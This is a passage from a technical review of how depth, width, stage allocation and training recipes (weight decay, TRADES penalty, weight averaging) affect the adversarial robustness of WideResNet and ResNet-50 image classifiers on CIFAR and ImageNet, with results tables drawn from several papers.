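Huang, Lu and colleagues named the combined rule RobustScaling and used it to design four networks, WRN-A1 to WRN-A4. These keep the ordinary WideResNet block and change only the numbers of blocks and channels. The parameter and multiply-add counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Depth | Width | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Nearest standard network | Its parameters (millions) |
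|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 18.7 | 5.1 | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 38.3 | 10.8 | WRN-34-12 | 66.5 |
| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 75.2 | 20.2 | WRN-46-14 | 128 |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 147 | 40.4 | WRN-70-16 | 267 |

Each scaled network has just over half the parameters of the standard one and needs a similar amount of computation, at most 13% more. The reduction in parameters comes from the last stage. In WRN-A1, that stage has 25% of the parameters and does 6% of the computation, compared with about 76% and 34% in a standard WideResNet. WRN-A1's second stage does 62% of its computation.

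At similar computation, the scaled networks were about 2 points more robust than the standard ones. The exact gain is unclear because one plot marks it as 1.8 points under CW-40, the main text gives about 2, and the supplement gives about 2.5 under AutoAttack. None of the results tables lists WRN-A1 to WRN-A4, so there are no individual AutoAttack scores to check.

The supplement also gives a rough idea of where the gain comes from. For a small network, the full rule scored about 2 points higher than a version that only reallocated blocks among the stages, and about 1 point higher than one that only reallocated channels. If the full gain over WRN-28-10 is about 2 points, moving blocks alone produced almost none of it at this size and moving channels alone produced about half. The rest came from making the whole network deeper and narrower.

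This helps explain why the 2021 search found no useful combined rule. The combined networks in that search kept the early stages at full width, whereas RobustScaling makes those stages much deeper and narrower.

### Does WRN-A1 beat WRN-70-16?

The 2022 preprint by Huang, Lu and colleagues claims that WRN-A1, the smallest of these networks, is more robust than WRN-70-16 despite having 14 times fewer parameters and needing 8 times less computation. The ratios calculated from the layer sizes are 14.3 and 7.6, which confirms the savings. The 2023 conference version omits the comparison with WRN-70-16 and compares WRN-A1 only with WRN-34-R, which it describes as similarly robust.

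The two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that WRN-A1's lead over WRN-70-16 is small. WRN-34-R scored 54.77% under CW-40 and WRN-70-16 scored 54.52%. If WRN-A1 is about as robust as WRN-34-R, it beats WRN-70-16 by only a few tenths of a point. It is safer to conclude that WRN-A1 matches the larger network with only 7% of its parameters.

WRN-70-16 is also fairly easy to match under this training recipe. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 52.80%, only 1.14 points above that of WRN-28-10. With the stronger recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues, which includes CutMix, the gap between those two networks was 2.57 points. Large networks seem to gain more from the stronger recipe, so a small network that matches WRN-70-16 under this recipe might not match it under the stronger one.

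The practical savings may also be smaller than 14-fold. WRN-A1's convolutions output 4.2 million activations, and WRN-70-16's output 10.6 million, only 2.5 times as many. WRN-A1 needs about the same computation as WRN-28-10, but it has 63% more activations and must run 74 layers in sequence instead of 28.

### RobustResNets change the block as well

The same paper also introduces RobustResNet-A1 to RobustResNet-A4, which use the same stage depths and width settings as WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 but a different residual block. Their results therefore reflect the change of block as well as depth and width.

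The new block is a bottleneck, like those in ImageNet ResNets. It divides the channels of its 3×3 convolution into parts and feeds the output of each part into the next. It also includes a squeeze-and-excitation module, which rescales each channel by a weight computed from the averages of all the channels. The standard form of this module lowered robustness, but a version with a skip connection around it raised robustness.

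With TRADES and the baseline recipe, the RobustResNets were more robust under AutoAttack than standard networks with similar computation. The results are averages of three runs.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, RobustResNet | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, RobustResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 and A1 | 51.66% | 54.42% | 25.26% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 and A2 | 51.97% | 55.49% | 25.47% | 27.68% |
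| WRN-46-14 and A3 | 52.63% | 55.84% | 26.28% | 28.48% |
| WRN-70-16 and A4 | 52.80% | 56.29% | 26.12% | 29.00% |

The gains are 2.8 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 2.9 on CIFAR-100. For the largest size, Huang, Lu and colleagues report the scores needed to work out how much of this comes from the new proportions, though they don't compare them directly. They put the new block into a network with the proportions of WRN-70-16, which has 11 blocks and a widening factor of 16 in every stage.

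| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| New block, standard proportions | 270 | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |
| New block, new proportions (RobustResNet-A4) | 147 | 87.10% | 60.26% | 57.9% |

All three need about 39 billion multiply-adds. The block alone raised accuracy under CW-40 by 3.26 points. Changing the proportions then had almost no effect on robustness, adding about 0.1 points under CW-40 and losing 0.2 under PGD-20, but it cut the number of parameters by 46% and raised clean accuracy by 0.55 points. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with gains of 0.13 points under CW-40 and 0.37 under PGD-20.

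At this size, the new block and the new proportions together clearly gain less than the sum of their separate gains. The supplement implies the same, with gains of about 3 points from the block, 2.5 from scaling and just over 3.5 from both. This may be because the new block has more convolutions in sequence than an ordinary WideResNet block, so a network with only 11 blocks per stage may already have most of the depth it can use. If so, the best ratio of blocks to width would depend on the type of block, and 0.7 would apply only to the ordinary one.

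### Other datasets and a stronger recipe

Neither the paper nor its supplement tests WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 on datasets other than CIFAR-10 or with a stronger training recipe. Both sweeps and the ratio experiment used only CIFAR-10. The paper's results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, concern only activation functions, normalisation and filter sizes. The only tests of the new proportions under other conditions therefore come from the RobustResNets.

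Huang, Lu and colleagues trained some of these for 400 epochs with TRADES, weight averaging and CutMix. They compared the results with published scores for WideResNets instead of retraining those networks, so the training details may differ. All the figures below are for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Network | Baseline recipe | Stronger recipe |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 51.66% | 57.50% |
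| RobustResNet-A1 | 54.42% | 59.39% |
| WRN-70-16 | 52.80% | 60.07% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 55.49% | 60.00% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 56.29% | 61.10% |

With the stronger recipe, the RobustResNets still led at similar computation, but their lead shrank from 2.76 to 1.89 points for A1 and from 3.49 to 1.03 points for A4. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network, beat WRN-70-16, the largest, by 1.62 points with the baseline recipe but lost to it by 0.68 with the stronger one. With 500,000 extra images, A1 scored 63.70%, below the 65.88% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for WRN-70-16.

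The plain WRN-A1 has the same proportions without the improved block, so it would probably fall further behind. The claim that it beats a network 14 times its size is therefore unlikely to hold beyond the baseline recipe.

The largest design, which RobustBench lists as "WideResNet-A4", does better and almost matches WRN-70-16 when both use extra data. The leaderboard does not specify whether this network uses the ordinary block or the new one, but both versions have about 147 million parameters, 45% fewer than WRN-70-16.

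## Dividing a fixed budget among four stages on ImageNet

The sweep of 855 networks covered only three-stage networks trained on CIFAR-10, whereas residual networks for ImageNet usually have four stages. *RobArch* reports on more than 150 ImageNet networks, most of which differ from ResNet-50 in one part of the design. When varying one part, the researchers kept each network close to ResNet-50's 26 million parameters but let computation vary, which affects how most of the results should be read.

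### Training and testing

To train so many networks, the researchers used a fast method that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced in *Fast is better than free*. It replaces the multi-step attack with a single clipped step of 1.25ε from a random point within the limit ε. Training lasts 15 epochs, starting with small images and moving to larger ones. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way in 12 hours on four graphics cards.

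The researchers tested each network with PGD-10 on the full validation set at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The robust accuracies below are for 4/255 unless stated otherwise. Most networks have a single reported result, but the same group later trained ResNet-50 and four modified versions three times each. The standard deviations at 4/255 were between 0.10 and 0.31 points, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

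The final RobArch models use the 90-epoch recipe of *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), with three attack steps of size 2ε/3. The smallest, RobArch-S, reached 44.14% accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50. Only part of this gain comes from depth and width, because RobArch-S also has different first layers, a different activation function and squeeze-and-excitation modules. The evidence on depth and width alone comes from the earlier 15-epoch runs.

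### Three to six stages

The researchers sampled 36 ways of arranging the blocks. They kept ResNet-50's channel counts and gave any fifth or sixth stage the same width as the fourth. The multiply-adds in this section are calculated from the layer sizes for 224-pixel images.

| Stages | Networks | Multiply-adds (billions) | Average PGD-10 | Best PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6.3–12.5 | 32.2% | 33.24% |
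| 4 | 22 | 2.8–8.0 | 31.1% | 33.33% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2–4.0 | 27.7% | 29.88% |
| 6 | 1 | 1.7 | 20.0% | 20.00% |

The best four-stage network matched the best three-stage one with about 30% less computation, and the researchers continued with four stages. However, a three-stage network with depth 3-4-20 scored only 0.38 points lower than the best four-stage network while needing almost the same computation, 6.3 billion multiply-adds. It was 0.44 points ahead at 2/255 and 1.00 points behind at 8/255.

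The five- and six-stage networks used much less computation because their extra late blocks use up the parameter budget but add little computation. The five-stage network closest to ResNet-50 in computation scored 29.88%, 0.55 points lower, although it exceeded the budget by about 4 million parameters. These results are therefore weak evidence that a fifth stage is itself harmful.

### More blocks in each stage, then a sharp drop

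For four-stage networks, the researchers recommend increasing the number of blocks from the first stage to the third, then using less than a third as many in the fourth as in the third. Their best arrangement, 5-8-13-1, reached 33.33% robust accuracy and 57.35% clean accuracy, compared with 30.43% and 56.09% for ResNet-50.

It also uses 59% more multiply-adds, because removing two last-stage blocks frees enough weights for many more blocks in the earlier stages. Across the 22 sampled four-stage networks, the correlation between computation and robust accuracy is 0.77.

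With the same training, ResNet-101 scored 33.90%, using 7.8 billion multiply-adds and 45 million parameters. Interpolating between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 predicts about 32.7% to 32.9% for a network that uses as much computation as 5-8-13-1. By this rough estimate, about half a point of the 2.9-point gain comes from the arrangement and the rest from extra computation. The reduction in parameters is clearer, since 5-8-13-1 scores close to ResNet-101 with 43% fewer.

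Some of the sampled networks allow a fairer test because they match in both parameters and computation:

| Depth | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-8-13-1 | 25.7 | 6.5 | 57.35% | 33.33% |
| 2-12-12-1 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 55.89% | 31.45% |
| 2-9-13-1 | 25.8 | 6.1 | 57.89% | 32.84% |
| 2-13-8-2 | 25.8 | 6.1 | 55.86% | 30.96% |
| 3-4-6-3 (ResNet-50) | 25.6 | 4.1 | 56.09% | 30.43% |
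| 6-4-2-4 | 25.8 | 4.1 | 53.48% | 31.07% |

In the first two pairs, the network that follows the rule leads by 1.88 points, far more than the usual variation between runs, so the arrangement matters even when both budgets are equal. A large last stage does not always hurt robustness. In the last pair, depth 6-4-2-4 has most of its weights in the last stage and still beats ResNet-50 by 0.64 points, with lower clean accuracy.

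A short last stage is not enough on its own either. Depth 1-1-15-1 scored 31.45% and depth 2-8-5-3 scored 31.70%, with equal computation and nearly equal parameter counts. Huang and colleagues tested shortening only the last stage on CIFAR-10, but no network in this sample makes that change to ResNet-50.

### Three ways to change the width

The width of a bottleneck block depends on its number of output channels, the number of channels in its 3×3 convolution and the number of groups in that convolution. With two groups, each half of the output channels uses only half of the input channels, which halves the number of weights in the convolution. The researchers varied each of the three separately and adjusted the channel counts to stay near 26 million parameters.

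The first experiment changed how fast the output channels grow from stage to stage. ResNet-50 doubles them each time.

| Growth per stage | Output channels, first to last stage | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean | PGD-10, 2/255 | PGD-10, 4/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,112 to 1,112 | 19.9 | 56.77% | 43.18% | 31.08% | 13.68% |
| 1.5 | 512 to 1,728 | 7.7 | 57.17% | 44.05% | 32.04% | 14.06% |
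| 2 (ResNet-50) | 256 to 2,048 | 4.1 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 2.5 | 144 to 2,264 | 2.9 | 53.89% | 41.83% | 30.33% | 13.38% |
| 3 | 88 to 2,376 | 2.3 | 52.39% | 40.60% | 29.36% | 12.58% |

A growth of 1.5 was best in every column. Like the CIFAR-10 designs with a small last stage, it moves channels from the last stage to earlier ones. But it needs 88% more computation than ResNet-50, and ResNet-101 was 1.86 points more robust with about the same computation. Equal widths in every stage took almost five times the computation of ResNet-50 and gained only 0.65 points, so adding computation by widening early stages does not always improve robustness much.

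The second experiment changed the bottleneck ratio, the number of channels in the 3×3 convolution divided by the number of output channels. (The paper's formula inverts this ratio, but its values follow the definition here.) The best ratio depends on the strength of the attack. ResNet-50's ratio of 0.25 was more accurate than 0.5 on clean images and at 2/255. The two were practically tied at 4/255, and 0.5 led by 0.62 points at 8/255. A ratio of 0.125 scored slightly higher than both at 8/255, with 13.40%, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points below ResNet-50's.

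Ratios above 1 make the middle of the block wider than its ends. Using them throughout the network lowered robust accuracy, which fell to 25.30% at a ratio of 4. The drop came from the later stages. With a ratio of 4 in only the first two stages, the network scored 30.79%, slightly above ResNet-50, while a ratio of 2 in only the last two gave 28.52%. The best combination, 0.5 in the first two stages and 0.25 in the last two, reached 31.26%.

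Splitting the 3×3 convolutions into two groups and using the saved weights for more channels raised robust accuracy to 32.09%. Using more than two groups gave lower accuracy. A network that combined two groups with a growth of 1.5 and the best bottleneck ratios scored only 31.04%, so the individual gains were not additive.

### Trading width for depth at 26 million parameters

To compare depth with width directly, the researchers scaled the 5-8-13-1 pattern up and down and adjusted the channels to stay within the budget. All seven networks use two groups and a growth of about 1.5.

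| Depth | Layers | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean | PGD-10, 2/255 | PGD-10, 4/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 26 | 7.1 | 54.28% | 41.16% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 44 | 8.3 | 57.25% | 43.60% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 65 | 9.7 | 57.08% | 44.18% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 83 | 9.8 | 57.24% | 44.69% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 128 | 10.1 | 57.74% | 44.79% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
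| 10-16-26-2 | 164 | 10.3 | 61.36% | 44.92% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20-32-52-4 | 326 | 10.6 | 55.76% | 43.28% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

Making the networks deeper and narrower helped up to somewhere between 83 and 128 layers. Some of the early gain may come from extra computation, which rose by 37% over the first three networks. Extra computation is a less likely explanation for the 0.73-point gain from 65 to 83 layers, because it rose by only about 1%. Going to 128 layers added 0.10 points at 4/255 but lost 0.49 at 8/255, and the researchers chose 83 layers.

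The 164-layer network suffered what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but not stronger ones. Its clean accuracy jumped by 3.6 points, while its accuracy at 8/255 fell by 9.2 points. It still had the highest score of the seven networks at 2/255, so testing with only small perturbations would not have revealed the problem.

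This failure is a poor guide to how deep a robust network can usefully be. The 326-layer network did not show the same pattern, although it was less accurate than the 83-layer network. The recipe can also fail without added depth. Changing the first convolution of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 7×7 to 5×5 reduced its robust accuracy to 0.09%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the simple remedy of switching to PGD training whenever this kind of overfitting appears. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several others, but the researchers did not repeat the depth series with any of them. Xie and Yuille's 638-layer network, trained with a 30-step attack, was still gaining from depth, though without a fixed budget.

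Adding depth also worked better than adding width when the researchers enlarged RobArch-S to 46 million parameters. Deepening it to 7-11-18-1 gave 42.06%, compared with 41.43% for widening it. Both networks need about 11 billion multiply-adds, so this is the closest ImageNet counterpart to the CIFAR-10 comparison of WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, where the deeper network was ahead by a similar margin.

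At 104 million parameters, the result reversed. Widening the network while keeping its depth at 7-11-18-1 gave 43.81%, while narrower networks with depths 8-13-21-2 and 10-16-26-2 scored 43.09% and 42.85%. Neither deeper network had the jump in clean accuracy seen in the failed run. Both have two blocks in the last stage instead of one, so their lower scores may not be due to total depth alone.

### The width-to-depth ratio in Robust Principles

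Peng and colleagues turned these findings into a rule that applies to any number of stages. For a network with n stages, where stage i has Dᵢ blocks and Wᵢ channels in its 3×3 convolutions, they define

width-to-depth ratio = (1 / (n − 1)) × sum over i = 1, …, n − 1 of Wᵢ / Dᵢ

The sum leaves out the last stage. For ResNet-50, the first three stages give 64/3, 128/4 and 256/6, or about 21, 32 and 43, which average to 32.

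To find the best range, they trained randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. Robust accuracy tended to rise as the ratio fell, until training became unstable near zero. They then took the top 10% of networks at each perturbation limit and found that these groups overlapped at ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

Moving ResNet-50 towards this range raised its robust accuracy from 30.59% to 33.87% at almost the same parameter count. This 3.28-point gain is well established because it is much larger than the standard deviations over three training runs of each network, which were 0.15 and 0.10. Squeeze-and-excitation, a smoother activation function and changes to the first layers added another 5.78 points.

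The way the ratio counts channels is a problem. The final version of this network has depth 5-8-13-1, and its listed widths of 36, 72 and 140 in the first three stages give a ratio of 9.0. But widths that small would give roughly 8 million parameters, not 26 million. The parameter count matches only if each 3×3 convolution has two groups and the listed widths are per group. The published channel counts of RobArch-L, the same network as the largest ImageNet model in *Robust Principles*, are also twice what the listed widths imply.

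Calculated the same way as for ResNet-50, the ratios of the three ImageNet models are about 18, 15 and 23, all above the recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5. The models are still deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, so the general advice to go deeper and narrower holds. The range itself is harder to use because it is unclear whether the sampled networks had grouped convolutions and how their channels were counted.

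### Whether the rule held on CIFAR

The CIFAR WideResNets have no such ambiguity. Peng and colleagues replaced WRN-28-10, which has a ratio of 60, with a network that has a ratio of 12.6. The new network has a depth of 14-16-3 and a widening factor of 8 in every stage. Their versions of WRN-34-12 and WRN-70-16 also fall within the range. In all three, the last stage has far fewer blocks than either of the other two but the same widening factor. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the best value on their depth scale was about 0.7. The three redesigned networks lie between 0.57 and 0.64 on that scale, and the standard WRN-28-10 is at 0.29.

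Against AutoAttack, the new networks did better in all 14 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and all 13 on CIFAR-100. The gains varied widely with the training recipe, however:

| Training of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Standard | Modified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max loss | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
| 1 million synthetic images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |

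None of these comparisons changes the ratio alone, so they show that the whole design works on CIFAR but do not confirm the rule for depth and width. If the first stage runs at the usual 32×32 resolution, the modified WRN-28-10 also needs about 9.8 billion multiply-adds, nearly twice as many as the original. With TRADES, the extra computation and all the design changes together gained only 0.31 points.

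### Why the last stage may matter differently

The CIFAR and ImageNet studies both recommend a smaller last stage, but they start from different networks. The last stage holds 76% of the weights and does 34% of the computation in WRN-34-10, compared with 58% of the weights and 20% of the computation in ResNet-50. Shrinking this stage is therefore less useful in ResNet-50, except to free parameters for the other stages.

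The last stage may also have a different function in each network, though this is an inference from the layer sizes that neither group tested. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring positions in the last stage are 4 pixels apart in the original image. On ImageNet they are 32 pixels apart, the width of a whole CIFAR image. The last stage on ImageNet therefore represents the image much more coarsely, and the third stage, with 14×14 maps, may do more of what the last stage does on CIFAR. This would fit the best design, which puts 13 blocks in the third stage.

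The number of classes could matter too. The 10-10-4 network of Huang and colleagues gives its classifier 256 features to separate ten classes, and 256 might be too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 5-8-13-1 version of ResNet-50 avoids this risk because its last stage keeps 2,048 output channels, even though it is cut to one block.

However, Huang and colleagues trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage, and it was slightly more robust than the original at an equal parameter count. So a narrow last stage can work on ImageNet, at least when the other stages are enlarged. To isolate the last stage's effect, researchers would need to vary its depth and width while keeping the first three stages fixed, then repeat the test at equal computation.

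Some newer studies are related but don't make that comparison. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes a ResNet-50 and a wider version with 2.7 times the parameters, both trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The wider network was 1.3 to 4.0 points more robust at perturbation limits from 0.25 to 1, but 1.0 point less robust at a limit of 3. These limits probably apply to the overall length of the perturbation, not to each pixel. The extra width was not confined to one stage, so the result doesn't show the effect of widening only the last stage.

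*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compares larger ImageNet models, but its ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the others. *GRAPE* (2026) varies capacity within a network. It reports that a ResNet-18 with uneven channel counts achieves higher PGD-20 accuracy with fewer parameters and nearly equal computation. However, its method changes the channel counts during training, so the final shape may not account for the whole gain.

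## The same architecture under different training recipes

Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-28-10 beat the standard network by 3.5 points with one training loss and by 0.3 with another. The effect of the recipe itself is easier to see when the architecture is fixed. Several groups trained WRN-34-20 on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and their published robust accuracies range from 52.91% to 56.86%. This spread of about 4 points is four times the advantage that Gowal and colleagues found for a deeper network over a wider one of equal size.

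### Five scores for WRN-34-20

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) retrained this network while varying settings that most papers treat as minor details. Their best version scored 54.39%. The other four results come from the depth-and-width grid, Rice and colleagues, the final recipe of Gowal and colleagues, and hypersphere embedding, an earlier method that constrains the network's features to a sphere.

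| Robust accuracy | Source | Recipe | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.91% | Gowal and colleagues, grid | plain min-max loss | attack mixture |
| 53.38% | Rice and colleagues | plain min-max loss | attack mixture |
| 53.74% | Hypersphere embedding | a different treatment of the features | AutoAttack |
| 54.39% | Pang and colleagues | TRADES with stronger weight decay | AutoAttack |
| 56.86% | Gowal and colleagues, final recipe | TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU, batches of 512 | AutoAttack |

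The difference in attack explains almost none of the spread, because the mixture gives nearly the same scores as AutoAttack. The final network of Gowal and colleagues scored 56.82% under the mixture.

The first two rows come from nearly the same recipe. Pang and colleagues also followed it closely, apart from a shorter schedule, and reached 53.26% under AutoAttack. The three groups' results were about half a point apart, which gives a rough measure of how much differences in code and chance affect the results. The increase to 53.74% is too small to distinguish from that variation, but the increase to 56.86% is much larger.

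The recipe can also move the score further than these five results show. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-20 fell to 47.58% with the plain loss and a weaker weight decay, while Rebuffi and colleagues later reached 59.25% with CutMix. That range of nearly 12 points is almost five times the gap between the smallest and largest networks in the grid without extra data.

### What each change contributes

Gowal and colleagues measured most parts of the recipe on WRN-28-10, changing one setting at a time. The table gives the change in robust accuracy under the attack mixture, relative to a default network that scored 50.80% without extra data and 58.41% with it. (SiLU is strictly part of the architecture, but it leaves the depth, width and parameter count alone.)

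| Change | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of the plain loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging, decay rate 0.995 | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| Weight averaging, decay rate 0.999 | +1.41 | −1.25 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Batches of 512 (default 128, or 1,024 with extra data) | +0.88 | −0.66 |
| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| 4 attack steps instead of 10 | −2.89 | −2.92 |
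| No weight decay | −5.06 | −4.83 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | −3.31 | −0.54 |

The final recipe for WRN-34-20 combines TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and batches of 512. With a decay rate of 0.995 for weight averaging, the separate gains from these four changes add up to 3.89 points. The two WRN-34-20 scores under the attack mixture, 52.91% and 56.82%, differ by 3.91 points.

The match is this close partly by luck, because the separate gains come from a smaller network and gains of this kind usually overlap. On WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, added 0.55 points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, another smooth activation function, added 0.51 points. Using both added only 0.82.

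The gain from batch size is the least certain of the four. A batch of 512 beat the default of 128, but 256 and 1,024 both scored slightly below it. On WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues found that going from 128 to 512 instead lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 55.49%. They had raised the learning rate to 0.4 for the larger batches, while Gowal and colleagues used 0.2, so the best batch size may depend on the learning rate.

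Weight averaging is sensitive to its decay rate τ. After each step, the averaged weights become τ times their old value plus (1 − τ) times the current weights, so τ = 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Training took 78,000 steps without extra data and 19,500 with it. A window of 1,000 steps covers a much larger share of the shorter run, which may be why weight averaging helped in one setting and hurt in the other.

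Going from 10 to 16 attack steps increases training computation by about 55%, if the weight update counts as one more step. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-40-10 increases it by about the same amount. The extra depth gained 1.09 points without extra data and 1.06 with it, roughly twice as much as the extra attack steps. However, the extra steps don't make the finished network larger or slower.

### Weight decay can outweigh doubling the width

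Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Pang and colleagues compared 21 papers on adversarial training and found that nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. These small differences had a large effect on robustness, though few readers would look for them when comparing two methods.

The next table gives their AutoAttack results for two widths. "Batch" and "running" refer to the batch-normalisation statistics that the training attack used.

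| Loss and statistics | Weight decay | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, batch | 0.0001 | 46.43% | 47.58% | 1.15 |
| Plain, batch | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 49.03% | 0.31 |
| Plain, batch | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.26% | 1.07 |
| TRADES, batch | 0.0002 | 50.94% | 51.18% | 0.24 |
| TRADES, batch | 0.0005 | 53.83% | 54.22% | 0.39 |
| TRADES, running | 0.0002 | 51.54% | 50.59% | −0.95 |
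| TRADES, running | 0.0005 | 53.80% | 54.39% | 0.59 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy by 2.3 to 4.2 points. Doubling the width, which quadruples the parameters, never increased it by more than 1.15 points. In every matching pair, WRN-34-10 with the stronger weight decay was more robust than the wider network with the weaker one. Clean accuracy changed far less, so readers of a paper that reported only clean accuracy would have little reason to suspect a poor weight decay setting. Pang and colleagues' training curves show that networks with weaker weight decay learn faster at first but start to overfit earlier.

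In the last two rows, the better width depends on the weight decay, but this evidence is only suggestive because it rests on single results. In the same paper, Pang and colleagues repeated the final row with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 1% smaller than 8/255, and WRN-34-10 led by 0.22 points instead of trailing by 0.59. Such a small change in the limit should hardly affect the ranking of two widths, so much of the difference is probably noise.

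Gowal and colleagues found that weight decay had a much weaker effect. Their WRN-28-10, trained without extra data, lost only 0.08 points when they lowered it from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 lost 5.76. Both groups used batches of 128 and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, so these settings don't explain the difference. The two code bases may apply the same value differently. Whatever the cause, the best weight decay in one code base may not be the best in another.

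Weight decay matters for the evidence on the last stage because the 2021 search by Huang and colleagues and the sweep of 855 networks both used the weaker value of 0.0002. With the plain loss, Huang and colleagues' WRN-34-12 scored 49.18% under AutoAttack, close to the 48.72% of Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 at the same weight decay. At 0.0005, Pang and colleagues' standard WRN-34-10 reached 52.19%, 2.2 points above WRN-34-R, with about a third of the multiply-adds. With TRADES, it led WRN-34-R by about 0.3 points.

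Shrinking the last stage and strengthening weight decay may reduce some of the same overfitting, since that stage holds most of the weights that weight decay acts on. If so, shrinking the stage would help less at a weight decay of 0.0005. Comparing results across papers can't settle this because the learning-rate schedules differ, but training WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 at both weight decay values would.

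Using the same weight decay for every training method can favor some methods over others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 for most losses, but used 0.0002 for MART, which worked poorly at 0.0005 with weight averaging.

### The penalty weight and the better width

Wu and colleagues advise raising the penalty weight λ for wider networks, and their results show that the ranking of architectures can depend on the training recipe. With TRADES at λ = 6, WRN-34-5 had higher accuracy under PGD-20 than the wider WRN-34-10, at 54.50% against 54.23%. At λ = 18, WRN-34-10 was ahead, at 56.29% against 55.21%.

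The reversal is less solid than it looks. Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times, and at λ = 6 the averages were 54.45% ± 0.16 and 54.18% ± 0.39. The gap is about the size of its own standard error. The lead of the wider network at λ = 18, however, is about eight times its standard error. Three other attacks favoured the wider network at every penalty weight:

| Lead of WRN-34-10 over WRN-34-5 | λ = 6 | λ = 12 | λ = 18 |
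|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | −0.27 | +0.24 | +1.08 |
| Carlini–Wagner | +0.88 | +1.13 | +1.93 |
| FAB | +0.55 | +1.02 | +1.88 |
| Square Attack | +0.85 | +0.84 | +1.73 |

FAB lowered both networks' accuracy more than PGD-20 did, so its results deserve more weight. It is safer to conclude that the benefit of width roughly doubles or triples as λ rises from 6 to 18 than that the narrower network is better at λ = 6.

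Tuning each network separately gives similar results. The best penalty weight λ under PGD-20 was 9 for a widening factor of 1, 12 for a factor of 5 and 18 for a factor of 10. With each network at its best λ, WRN-34-10 led WRN-34-5 by 0.82 points. Comparing them at λ = 6 therefore understates the benefit of the extra width by 1.1 points under PGD-20, about as much as the depth effect in the grid.

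The effect was even larger with a related formula, in which λ = 1 corresponds to the plain loss. WRN-34-5 led by 0.75 points at λ = 1, and WRN-34-10 led by 1.68 at λ = 2. The wider network gained 5.7 points from λ = 1 to λ = 2, the largest value tested, and might have gained more at higher values. All of these scores come from PGD-20, so the gains may be smaller under AutoAttack.

The grid kept λ at 1, which could have favoured its narrower networks, but Wu and colleagues' theory doesn't clearly predict a bias towards depth. Their bound on the steepness of the loss grows with √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. The product of depth and widening factor is 690 for WRN-46-15 and 560 for WRN-28-20, so the bound is about 11% higher for the deeper network. By that reasoning, the deeper network should need the larger penalty. The bound is only a weak guide to WideResNets, because it covers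 fully connected networks whose weights stay near their starting values.

### Larger networks gain more from stronger recipes

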